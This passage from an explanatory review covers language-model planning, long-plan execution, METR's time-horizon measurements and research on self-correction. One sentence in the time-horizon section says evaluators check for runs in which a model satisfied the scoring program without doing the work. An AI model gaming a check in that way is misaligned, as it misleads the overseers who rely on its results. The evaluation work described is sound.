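Gemini solved about half as many Rovers tasks as Scorpion Maidu and did clearly worse in Sokoban, where the agent can push boxes but not pull them, so one wrong push can make a task impossible. Its failures in Miconic are more surprising, because carrying passengers one at a time always works and finding a valid plan therefore requires hardly any search. All three classical planners solved all 45 Miconic tasks. The largest tasks have hundreds of passengers, and Gemini may have failed to keep track of them.

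To test the retrieval explanation, Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name with a random string. GPT-4.1 then solved no tasks, which fits Kambhampati's account. The number of tasks GPT-5 solved fell by a quarter, from 205 to 152, while Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by only 6%. Gemini wrote much more reasoning on the scrambled tasks, so names still affect it.

Gemini's written reasoning shows that it consistently recognized four of the scrambled domains (Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport) from their structure alone, so it may have used strategies from its training text. It never recognized the other four, but its net loss was seven tasks in each group, so recognizing a domain apparently isn't necessary for solving it. Like the "causal parrots" argument, the objection that the model takes general methods from text would also apply to people.

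A stronger objection to planning with language models is the computing resources they need. The classical planners ran with 8 GiB of memory and typically took only seconds on the tasks they solved. DeepSeek-R1, which solved 157 tasks, needs more than 1,000 GiB of memory on specialized processors. For a problem already written in PDDL, a classical planner is usually the sensible choice.

### How close the plans come to the shortest

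The competition-based comparison accepted any valid plan. Bohnet and colleagues measured how often Gemini 3 Pro and LAMA, a satisficing planner, find a shortest one. They used Blocksworld tasks for which they could calculate the minimum plan length. Most of the tasks were very large, with towers of up to about a thousand blocks.

| Type of task | Tasks | Solved by LAMA | Solved by Gemini | Gemini's shortest plans |
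|---|---|---|---|---|
| Towers, heights and goals all grow | 33 | 7 | 16 | 16 |
| One block to reach in ever taller towers | 48 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| One goal block in each of many towers | 43 | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| Two goal blocks in each of many towers | 50 | 10 | 18 | 5 |

According to the paper's abstract, language models track the optimum "with near-perfect precision". That is true of the tasks Gemini solved in the first two types, but Gemini failed on about two thirds of the tasks overall. In the first type, it found a shortest plan for each of the 15 easiest tasks, which needed up to 422 steps, and for only one harder task. It solved about as many tasks when they were rewritten as changes to an abstract graph, with no mention of blocks.

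LAMA's results are also hard to compare with Gemini's because the researchers gave LAMA only 60 seconds per task. An optimal planner with the same limit solved almost none of the tasks.

The bottom row is the most informative because its tasks start with two goal blocks in the same tower. In the other tasks, each block that belongs in the goal tower starts in a separate tower, so clearing one tower after another and then stacking the blocks gives a shortest plan. In the bottom row, placing some blocks directly on the goal tower while clearing takes fewer steps. Gemini usually kept to the simpler routine, and its plans were typically 25% to 35% too long. It had difficulty taking account of one sub-goal while working on another, which is the problem the three-block puzzle illustrates. LAMA's plans were even longer. In a task that needed 152 steps, LAMA used 260 and Gemini used 182.

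### Pairing a model with a planner

Models and planners can also work together, as Kambhampati recommended. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model translates a plain-language request into PDDL, other calls to the model repair mistakes, and a classical planner finds the plan. On four PlanBench domains, GPT-5.4 alone scored between 7% and 49%. With the planner it scored 90% in one domain and 100% in the other three. Gemini 3 Flash scored about 97% or more in all four domains with or without the planner.

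GPT-5.4's low scores probably understate how well it can plan. GPT-5 mini, a smaller and older model, averaged 77% alone on the same domains, against 28% for GPT-5.4. A difference in how much each model reasoned could explain the gap. The scores are also uncertain because GPT-5 mini graded the answers, and when it graded the same answers repeatedly, the results differed by up to 12 percentage points.

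A planner cannot help if the problem statement is ambiguous. On Natural Plan's trip-planning tasks, GPT-5.4 scored about 5% alone and 3% with the planner. La Malfa and colleagues found that the reference answers count a travel day in both cities, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini count it only in the city of departure. A model could therefore lose the planning point in Hendrycks and colleagues' definition of AGI because it counts travel days differently from the reference answers.

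The translation can also go wrong. *SokoBench* (2026) gave reasoning models a planner and a verified description of Sokoban's rules, so they only had to describe the starting position and the goal. Without the planner, the models struggled with solutions longer than about 25 to 30 moves, and the planner helped only slightly. On long Sokoban corridors, La Malfa and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash's score fell from 78% alone to 20% with their system.

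For *LeanPlan*, a system from October 2026, Pereira, Corrêa and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol write a heuristic for each domain and a proof that the heuristic is admissible. Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verifies the proof. A* then uses the heuristic on new tasks without further help from the model.

The heuristic for the lift domain shows how this works:

h = 2W + R + F

For a lift that must deliver its passengers, the heuristic h = 2W + R + F gives a lower bound on the number of actions remaining, where W is the number of passengers waiting, R the number riding, and F the number of other floors at which the lift must still stop. Each waiting passenger has to board and leave, each rider has to leave, and each floor requires at least one move. With three people waiting, one riding and four floors to visit, at least 2 × 3 + 1 + 4 = 11 actions remain. To prove that h is admissible,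 it is enough to show that h is zero at the goal and that no action lowers it by more than one.

GPT-5.6 Sol produced a heuristic and a valid proof in all 13 domains tested, averaging $17.30 and 70 minutes per domain. With these heuristics, the system found shortest plans for 281 of 900 competition tasks in at most five minutes each, while Scorpion, a leading optimal planner, found 221. In three domains that were not public before the experiment, the system found shortest plans for 67 of 270 tasks and Scorpion for 51.

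Much of the advantage came from the Spanner domain, where the new system solved 72 tasks and Scorpion solved 30. Scorpion did better in four of the ten competition domains. Even so, the result answers the objection about guarantees. Lean checks what the model works out about a domain, and the search does the planning, so no one has to trust the model. The guarantee still depends on the PDDL describing the problem accurately.

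### Goals that nobody can reach and facts that nobody has supplied

In the Spanner domain, a worker walks along a one-way path, picking up spanners that can each tighten only one nut. If the worker passes too many spanners without picking them up, too few remain to tighten all the nuts, and no plan can reach the goal. One valid plan is enough to prove that a goal is reachable, while proving that it is unreachable requires an argument that covers every possible sequence of actions, such as showing that there are more loose nuts than spanners the worker carries or can still reach.

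Older language models rarely identified unsolvable tasks. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, 50 tasks in plain language, ten of which had no solution. The best combination of model and prompt solved 78% of the solvable tasks, but across all runs the models identified fewer than 10% of the unsolvable ones. They almost never labeled a solvable task impossible. An earlier reasoning model, o1-preview, had identified 27% of unsolvable Blocksworld tasks. Models showed a similar bias in CausalDS, where they often answered causal questions that had no answer.

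*What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a partial explanation. It analyzed open models' answers to eight kinds of planning questions and found evidence that checking single steps, such as whether an action is possible now and what it would change, is a separate ability from judging what is reachable at all. Larger models and longer reasoning improved step checking but hardly affected judgments of reachability. The models had at most 27 billion parameters, so the finding may not hold for the strongest systems.

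An agent may also have to plan without knowing the whole starting state. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, had models find their way to a coin in a nine-room building. The models knew which room contained the coin but not how the rooms connected. Cautious agents planned only as far as their observations allowed, while bold agents guessed the missing connections, planned all the way to the coin and replanned when a move failed. Both reached the coin about equally often. The bold agents made many more failed moves and saved few calls to the model, unless they had statistics about the building, such as that room 3 lies west of room 8 in 83% of cases. With such statistics, they needed about 40% fewer calls than the cautious agents.

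But bold agents that wrote PDDL for a classical planner treated these probabilities almost as facts. Classical PDDL encourages this because it has no way to express that a connection is probably there, so the model has to include it or leave it out. The statistics in the experiment were accurate, and a wrong guess led only to a failed move. An agent repairing a machine might get misleading statistics or take a step that it cannot undo. Some planners can handle probabilities explicitly, but they need a complete model of the problem, which people usually write by hand.

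## Carrying out long plans

An agent with a correct plan still has to execute it, and a slip at any step can ruin the result. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers have often mistaken failures of execution for failures of reasoning or planning.

### How small errors add up

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, the steps are independent, and a single error spoils the whole task. Its chance of completing n steps is then pⁿ, which falls to one half when

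n = ln 0.5 / ln p ≈ 0.69 / (1 − p)

| Success per step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps until the chance is 80% | Steps until the chance is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.00003 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 22 | 69 |
| 0.999 | 0.90 | 223 | 693 |
| 0.9999 | 0.99 | 2,231 | 6,931 |

An agent whose accuracy per step improves from 0.99 to 0.999 gains less than one percentage point on a test of single steps, but can handle tasks ten times as long. This is why Sinha and colleagues think short tests create the illusion that progress is slowing.

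Self-correction can help an agent complete long plans just as greater accuracy can. If an agent with p = 0.99 catches and repairs nine errors in ten before they do any damage, only one step in a thousand still goes wrong, and its chance of success falls to half after 693 steps instead of 69. This is the practical case for calling self-correction a requirement. But the agent must also avoid changing steps that were already right. If it mistakenly turns one correct step in a hundred into a wrong one, its error rate rises to about 1.1%, slightly worse than the 1% it would have without checking.

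### LeCun's argument that errors compound

Yann LeCun applied the same formula to language models in slides for a debate at New York University in March 2023. One is titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", where "autoregressive" means generating text one token at a time. If every token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as answers get longer. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix this.

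The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that errors are independent and that none can be undone. A reasoning model can write that its last step was wrong and go back, and it does this through further autoregressive generation. Whether an error can be undone also depends on the task. A technician can remove a wrong fuse but can't undo burning out the motor.

For a given average error rate, a model completes more long plans if its errors cluster in the same attempts. Suppose a model makes no errors in half its attempts but misinterprets the instructions in the other half, where it has a 2% chance of error at each step. Its average error rate is 1%, as before, but it completes 100 steps without an error 57% of the time, compared with 37% if the errors were independent.

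The argument also puts no lower limit on e. GPT-5 wrote a valid 1,729-step plan without tools in the competition tasks described earlier. If each step took ten tokens, a model would need to make no more than about one fatal error per 25,000 tokens to have even odds of writing such a plan. Language models reached that range while still generating one token after another. LeCun's formula still implies that at any fixed rate of unrepaired errors, some tasks will be too long.

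### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known dispute over long execution concerns a puzzle with three pegs and a tower of disks. The player must move the tower to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A complete method for N disks is short:

1. Move the top N − 1 disks to the spare peg.
2. Move the largest disk to the target peg.
3. Move the other N − 1 disks on top of it.

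The first and last steps use the same method on a smaller tower, so each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The plan is short, but carrying it out takes 2ᴺ − 1 moves for N disks, which is 7 for three, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), researchers at Apple used this puzzle and three others to compare reasoning models, such as DeepSeek's R1, with similar models that do not write out their reasoning, such as DeepSeek's V3. They made the puzzles harder by adding disks, checkers, blocks or travelers, and checked every move with a simulator. On easy puzzles, the standard models did at least as well as the reasoning models and used fewer tokens. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but on the hardest ones the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi this happened by about ten disks, and giving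 the models the method in the prompt did not help. The paper concluded that reasoning models eventually meet "the same fundamental limitations as their non-thinking counterparts".

*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), whose human author credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing, objected that the tests failed to separate the ability to reason from the ability to write out every move, which the models were required to do. It also objected that some of the puzzles had no solution.

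The point about unsolvable puzzles is correct. In the River Crossing puzzle, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be left together. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, the puzzle has no solution, yet the Apple researchers counted every answer as a failure. The limit on output length explains less. If a model needs ten tokens per move and can produce 64,000, it runs out of room in the Tower of Hanoi at 13 disks. Ten disks need only about 10,000 tokens, so the limit alone does not explain a collapse at that size.

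The *Comment* also said that solution length is a poor guide to difficulty, and the Apple results support this. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made about 100 correct moves on a ten-disk tower but went wrong after about four in a River Crossing puzzle that needs only 11, which is too early for a shortage of tokens to be the cause.

*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025) repeated two of the tests. Given only solvable River Crossing puzzles, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs. They still failed at the Tower of Hanoi with about eight disks, even when they could write the solution in stages. The reasoning models of mid-2025 therefore had a real weakness on that puzzle.

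Sinha and colleagues attribute the collapse to execution, since the models knew the method and followed it correctly for many moves before the first error. The simple model of compounding errors supports this explanation. An agent that gets 99% of moves right would solve the puzzle 73% of the time with five disks, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and almost never with ten. Because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves, a small, constant error rate looks like a sudden collapse. An agent that can run code avoids the problem, because the three-step method can be written as a very short program.

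### Execution when the plan is supplied

To study execution alone, Sinha and colleagues designed a task that requires no planning. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each paired with a whole number from −99 to 99. At every turn it gets one or more of these words, looks up their values and adds them to a running total.

The researchers first had open models with 4 to 32 billion parameters answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the smallest got the first step right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to make an error within 15 turns. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce this, so the model must have become less accurate as it went on.

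The decline could come from the growing length of the text or from the errors in it. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones, some of them wrong, and measured its accuracy at turn 100. They judged each turn against the total just before it, so carrying forward a wrong total did not count as a new error. Accuracy fell below its starting level even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length does some harm, though models with more than 200 billion parameters largely overcame this. The models made more new errors when more of the earlier answers were wrong, and larger size did not reduce this effect.

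Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. In their explanation, a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will continue a series of mistakes with another mistake. Self-conditioning cannot explain the failures within 15 turns, because a model that has not yet made an error has no errors to imitate. It mainly makes recovery harder, since an agent that has just gone wrong is more likely to get the next step wrong. Telling the models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem, but deleting the earlier turns reduced it.

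Earlier errors did not make reasoning models less accurate. With written reasoning switched on, Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 after a history of nothing but errors as after a correct one. This may be because their training rewards correct answers more than likely continuations, or because they no longer see their reasoning from earlier turns and so approach each turn afresh. The experiment did not distinguish between these explanations. The claim that a language model's errors lead to more errors was therefore true of many models in 2025, but not of language models in general.

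The researchers also measured how many values a model could add up in one turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432, Grok 4 managed 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120. If errors were independent, GPT-5 would be making about one error in 10,000 steps. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, two of the largest open models of the time, could not add more than six. A long sum is an easy test because a model can add the numbers in groups. The researchers call improvement on it necessary but not sufficient for long tasks in the real world.

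### A million moves without an error

A harness can complete a long task reliably with an unreliable model if each step needs only a little information. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model, to complete all 1,048,575 moves of the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi. Each call gave the model only the current position, the previous move and the rule for choosing the next one. Self-conditioning could not occur because no call included the full history.

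For every move, the harness kept asking until one answer was ahead of all the others by k votes. It threw out answers that were too long or badly formatted, which are often signs that a model is confused. If each vote is correct with probability p, independently of the rest, the chance that a wrong answer wins is at most

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))ᵏ)

With p = 0.99 and k = 3, the chance of error on each move is about one in a million, which gives about a 34% chance of completing the whole puzzle. With k = 4 the chance of completing it rises to 99%, while a single vote per move would leave practically no chance. The number of votes needed per move grows slowly because the required lead increases only with the logarithm of the number of moves.

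Voting does not help if the model makes the same mistake every time, because the wrong answer then wins the vote. The method also needs someone to supply a plan and divide it into steps that can be carried out with little knowledge of earlier steps. A technician looking for a hidden fault has no such plan, since each finding changes what to do next. The result shows that a system can complete very long tasks with components that make errors, but much of its success comes from the harness.

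### Measuring length in human time

The number of steps in a task depends on how finely it is divided, so step counts are hard to compare across kinds of work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes humans. Its *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, the time humans typically take to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

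METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. It estimates the times for the rest. A model attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it satisfied the scoring program without doing the work. METR then fits a logistic curve, which one can write as

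P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)ᵇ)

where t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. At t = h the probability is one half. If h is two hours and b is 1, the model succeeds on 80% of half-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 20% of eight-hour tasks.

The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, and when models can do a task, they usually finish it several times faster than people would. METR also excludes work that is long only because there is a lot of it, so a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as one-hour tasks. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who remembers what has already been tried.

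The results for GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, show that compounding slips explain only some failures. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had an even chance of success on every such task, six attempts would all end the same way on only about one task in 32. Most of GPT-5's failures must therefore have come from something particular to the task, such as missing knowledge or a poor approach, and trying again would not have helped.

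### From one hour to 27

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour, and horizons had been doubling about every seven months. METR (2026) revised the doubling time for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131, or a little over four months, after enlarging its set of tasks. By then the newest models could do nearly all the tasks, which made their horizons hard to measure. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR warned that figures above 16 hours were unreliable.

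METR then added longer and harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report in November that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold per year. On the new tasks with checkable answers, public models have horizons of up to 27 hours, or about three and a half working days. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, these models usually match or beat the skilled humans it tested.

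The trend is more certain than the horizons. Faisal (2026) points out in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times for the new tasks are estimates. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis by a pseudonymous blogger, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, made horizons 28% to 47% longer. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR had given the harder tasks to stronger people, but the blogger did not have the data to test this.

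Equal proportional increases in the time a task takes humans also need not reflect equal gains in AI ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. The tenfold increase from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than the one from 30 minutes to five hours. Some of the earlier growth in time horizons may overstate how much models had improved, but horizons are now far longer than 30 minutes.

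### What a time horizon leaves out

METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs because they come with complete instructions and need no background knowledge. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours' work by a new hire rather than by someone who already knows the project. In its studies, agents did worse on messier tasks, and their results were substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole than when a program scored it. Kinniment and colleagues' update includes some work that no program can score. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard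 expected of an employee.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, estimates the difference using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own use of AI. At 80% success, the horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long. The comparison is rough because it uses a general index of AI ability to estimate what METR would have measured. The 80% threshold is also very sensitive to bad tasks, because no model can reach it if more than one request in five is impossible or too vague for anyone to carry out, however short the tasks are. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason not to assume that a model with a 27-hour horizon can do three days of ordinary office work.

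People who rely on an agent usually also need it to succeed far more than half the time. METR reports 80% horizons but not 99% horizons, because measuring those would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. As a rough estimate, the logistic curve with b = 1 gives a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours a 99% horizon of only 16 minutes. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate. If the 99% horizon also doubles every 3.6 months, it would take about two years to reach 27 hours.

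## Detecting and revising one's own errors

Errors compound over a long task, so an agent has to correct some of its own. Suppose a technician agent replaces a fuse to fix a conveyor, and the new fuse blows. The agent has to notice that something is wrong, trace the mistake to its diagnosis rather than to how it fitted the fuse, and produce a better diagnosis. Once the conveyor runs properly, the agent has to stop making repairs, because more of them can't help and may damage a working machine.

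An agent can be good at one part of self-correction and bad at another. *AhaPro* (2026) cites earlier work in which language models corrected their reasoning better when they were told where the error was, so part of their difficulty was finding it. Knowing when to stop revising is a separate skill. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (2026) found that some methods that corrected very often on mathematics problems still had poor final accuracy.

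The blown fuse is external feedback, which intrinsic self-correction works without. External checks help a great deal, but an agent often has to commit to a decision before it can get one, as when the technician orders a part that takes a week to arrive.

### When a second look pays

Suppose a model's first answers are right with probability a. On review, it spoils a right answer with probability h and repairs a wrong one with probability f. Its accuracy then becomes

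a(1 − h) + (1 − a)f

With h = 0.05 and f = 0.2, the result depends heavily on how good the model was to begin with:

| First answers right | After one review | After five reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.575 | 0.73 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.84 |

Review raises accuracy only if a, the model's accuracy before review, is below f / (f + h), where f is the fraction of wrong answers that review corrects and h is the fraction of right answers that it makes wrong. Here that threshold is 0.8. A model that is right 95% of the time has 19 right answers for every wrong one, so review helps it only if f is more than 19 times h. If review corrected one in five of its wrong answers and made one in 200 of its right answers wrong, its accuracy would rise to about 0.955. Even if review made no right answers wrong, accuracy would rise by only one percentage point. Stronger models therefore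 gain less from review at a given f and lose more at a given h.

If h and f stay the same from one review to the next, repeated review moves every model's accuracy toward 0.8, as the right-hand column shows. Models that start above 0.8 become less accurate, which is why stopping matters.

The share of wrong answers a model corrects (f) and the share of right answers it makes wrong (h) both depend on how well it detects errors. Suppose it flags half of its wrong answers and replaces 40% of those with right ones, so f = 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. Suppose it also flags 10% of its right answers and replaces half of those with wrong ones, so h = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05. If the model is right 80% of the time before revising, revision corrects 4% of all answers and makes another 4% wrong, so accuracy stays at 80% even though the model detects half of its errors.

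### Early models often made their answers worse

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer and then answer again. GPT-4's accuracy on 200 grade-school mathematics problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and to 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review. The researchers suspect that asking the model to look for problems led it to choose other options, many of which looked relevant. The wording of the review prompt also affected GPT-4 Turbo's results, but none of the three prompts they tried raised its accuracy.

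Huang and colleagues found that some earlier studies reporting successful self-correction had used the correct answers to decide when a model should stop revising. This sets h to zero, so accuracy cannot fall, and GPT-4's accuracy rose to 97.5% with this method. But someone who already has the correct answers has little need for the model. The researchers concluded that the models could not judge whether their own reasoning was correct, and that the key to self-correction is to prevent models from changing right answers to wrong ones.

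These results come from 2023 models that were asked to review their work in a separate prompt, so they do not rule out self-correction while a model is still working. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in the reasoning of several open-weight models. The models often recovered within the same response, even those not trained in long reasoning. The researchers suggest that the training of reasoning models strengthened an existing tendency to self-correct.

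### The same error in a different place

If a model leaves an error standing, it may not know enough to recognize the error, or it may fail to use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separates these explanations by showing a model the same error in two places. In the simplest kind of problem, the question is what 1 + 1 is and the error is "The answer is 3". The error appears either in the user's message or at the start of the model's own reply, which the model then continues. Other problems contain faulty steps in longer mathematical solutions. The blind spot is

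1 − (accuracy when the error is the model's own) / (accuracy when it is the user's)

A blind spot of 0 means the model does equally well in both cases, and a value of 1 means it never recovers from an error in its own reply. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%. Adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%, to roughly 7%. DeepSeek-V3, for example, reached the right answer in 57% of cases after an error of its own and in 90% with "Wait" added. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reached the right answer in 91% of cases.

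The models evidently had the knowledge to correct most of these errors. Tsui attributes the blind spot to the training examples for ordinary chat models, which are mostly polished answers and almost never show a writer noticing a mistake. Reasoning models, whose output is full of words like "wait" and "however", had little or no blind spot on average, but one small reasoning model had a blind spot of 49% on the trivial problems and almost none on the hardest set.

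The result is weaker evidence about whether "Wait" would help in ordinary use. Every problem in the main tests contains an error, so the tests don't measure how often a model changes a right answer to a wrong one. A model that reconsidered every answer would do well on such a test and could still lose accuracy in practice. The errors are also planted, so they differ from those the model would have made itself.

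### An account based on how errors spread

Petrova and Vejsiu (2026), in *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation*, offer a mathematical explanation of the blind spot. As a model generates text, a small change in its internal state at one step alters its state at the next. Petrova and Vejsiu combine these effects over a stretch of text into one matrix and calculate its spectral radius ρ, the size of its largest eigenvalue. When the matrix is applied repeatedly, every disturbance dies away if ρ is below 1, but some persist or grow if ρ is 1 or more. They claim that a model has a blind spot exactly when ρ is at least 1. They estimate ρ at 1.31 for Llama-3-8B, which has a blind spot of 64%, and at 0.74 for the reasoning model QwQ-32B, which has a blind spot of 7%.

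The theory does not explain the experiment it sets out to explain. It treats a model's own error as a disturbance of the internal state and a user's error as fixed text, but in Tsui's main tests both errors are the same fixed text, which the researcher inserted in one place or the other. Its account of "Wait" is also inconsistent. A correcting word is supposed to work if it disturbs the state, on a scale from 0 to 1, by more than

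(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

This threshold is zero or negative whenever ρ is at least 1, so any word should remove the blind spot in models that have one. Petrova and Vejsiu concede that the threshold is "vacuous" in that range. To explain the effect of "Wait", they use ρ = 0.95, a value at which their theory predicts no blind spot.

Tsui has more direct evidence about the mechanism. In two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, he found a pattern of internal activity that differs depending on whether an error appears in the user's message or in the model's reply. Shifting the activity toward the user-message pattern generally made the models correct more errors in their own replies, while shifts in a random direction mostly did not. Adding "Wait" barely changed this pattern, so the prompt must work in some other way.

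### What reasoning models do with an error

Reasoning models can recover from an error without visibly correcting it. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) planted errors in the written reasoning of several such models. On grade-school problems, models from DeepSeek's R1 family visibly corrected the error in fewer than 6% of cases, but in 55% to 78% of cases they gave the right final answer while leaving the error in the text. Qwen3-4B visibly backtracked much more often, in 43% of the grade-school problems and 82% of the harder ones. A count of visible corrections therefore understates how often some models recover, and a person who finds a mistake in a model's reasoning cannot assume that the answer depends on it.

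Calculating h and f requires a test that includes both right and wrong first answers. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models answer questions and then revise their answers with no outside feedback. They report changed answers as a share of all questions, and dividing by the share of first answers that were right or wrong gives h and f. The table shows h and f for three of the models on logic puzzles and difficult multiple-choice reasoning questions.

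| Model and task | Right at first | Right answers spoiled (h) | Wrong answers repaired (f) | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 76% | 0% | 74% | 94% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, logic puzzles | 79% | 0.5% | 68% | 93% |
| Gemini 3 Pro, logic puzzles | 97% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning | 35% | 38% | 20% | 34.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.1, reasoning | 39% | 8% | 11% | 43% |
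| Gemini 3 Pro, reasoning | 84% | 3.5% | 25% | 85% |

On the reasoning questions, Gemini 3 Pro's rates are close to those of the invented model above, and its one-point gain is small enough to be chance. It avoided a loss because it rarely changed a right answer to a wrong one. If it had done so as often as Claude Haiku 4.5, its accuracy would have dropped from 84% to about 56%. Stav and colleagues suggest that a strong model may already correct itself while reasoning, which would leave fewer errors to find in a second pass.

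Accuracy can also rise without much error detection. On expert-level multiple-choice questions, DeepSeek V3.1 changed 63% of its right answers to wrong ones, yet its accuracy rose from 13.5% to 20% because so few of its first answers were right. This looks more like answering again than finding mistakes. In the word game Codenames, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced its first clue about 99% of the time and scored lower as a result.

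For the five models combined, revision raised scores on every task, so the 2023 finding no longer holds as a general rule. But the experiment did not compare revision with using the same effort to make more fresh attempts and choose an answer by vote, and its newest models are older than those of late 2026.

### Is checking easier than answering?

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct an answer doesn't give the right one in the first place. Part of the reason is that recognizing a right answer can be much easier than finding one. The logic puzzles in the table are satisfiability problems, where the task is to find true-or-false values that make a formula true. Thirty variables have about a billion possible combinations of values, but checking a proposed combination takes a single reading of the formula. A model that checks carefully will almost never reject a right answer,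 which fits the very low values of h.

Stav and colleagues found a similar pattern among the other reasoning tasks. They had two language models rate how easy it is to check answers to each kind of question, and revision improved accuracy more on the kinds rated easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65). This result depends on how accurate the models' ratings are. Revision tended to improve accuracy little or not at all, or to reduce it, on questions that were hard to check and needed little reasoning, such as which film to recommend.

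For many questions, checking has no such advantage. To confirm that no plan can reach a goal, an agent has to rule out every possible plan, as the Spanner tasks showed. Checking a recalled fact is also hard, because a model that has learned the wrong date for a battle will rely on the same faulty memory when it reviews its answer. Diagnosis falls in between. The technician agent can easily check that a seized bearing would explain the blown fuse, but this doesn't rule out other explanations.

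A model may check badly even where checking is easier in principle. *AhaPro* cites a study of mathematical search in which faulty checkers ranked wrong candidates above right ones and cut off lines of work that would have succeeded, so more searching helped less than it should have.

### When errors and checks fail together

If two reviews each catch half of a model's errors, and they miss errors independently, together they catch three quarters. But if both miss the same errors because the model lacks some piece of knowledge, the second review catches nothing new.

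Tsui's results on models' own errors suggest that such shared failures are common. When he took errors that models had left uncorrected in their own work and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Changing where an error appears therefore helps much less with natural errors than with planted ones. Lack of knowledge is a likely reason for many of the misses, though these results cannot confirm it. If a model that is right 80% of the time repaired even 10.8% of its errors, reviewing would improve its accuracy only if it spoiled fewer than one in 37 of its right answers.

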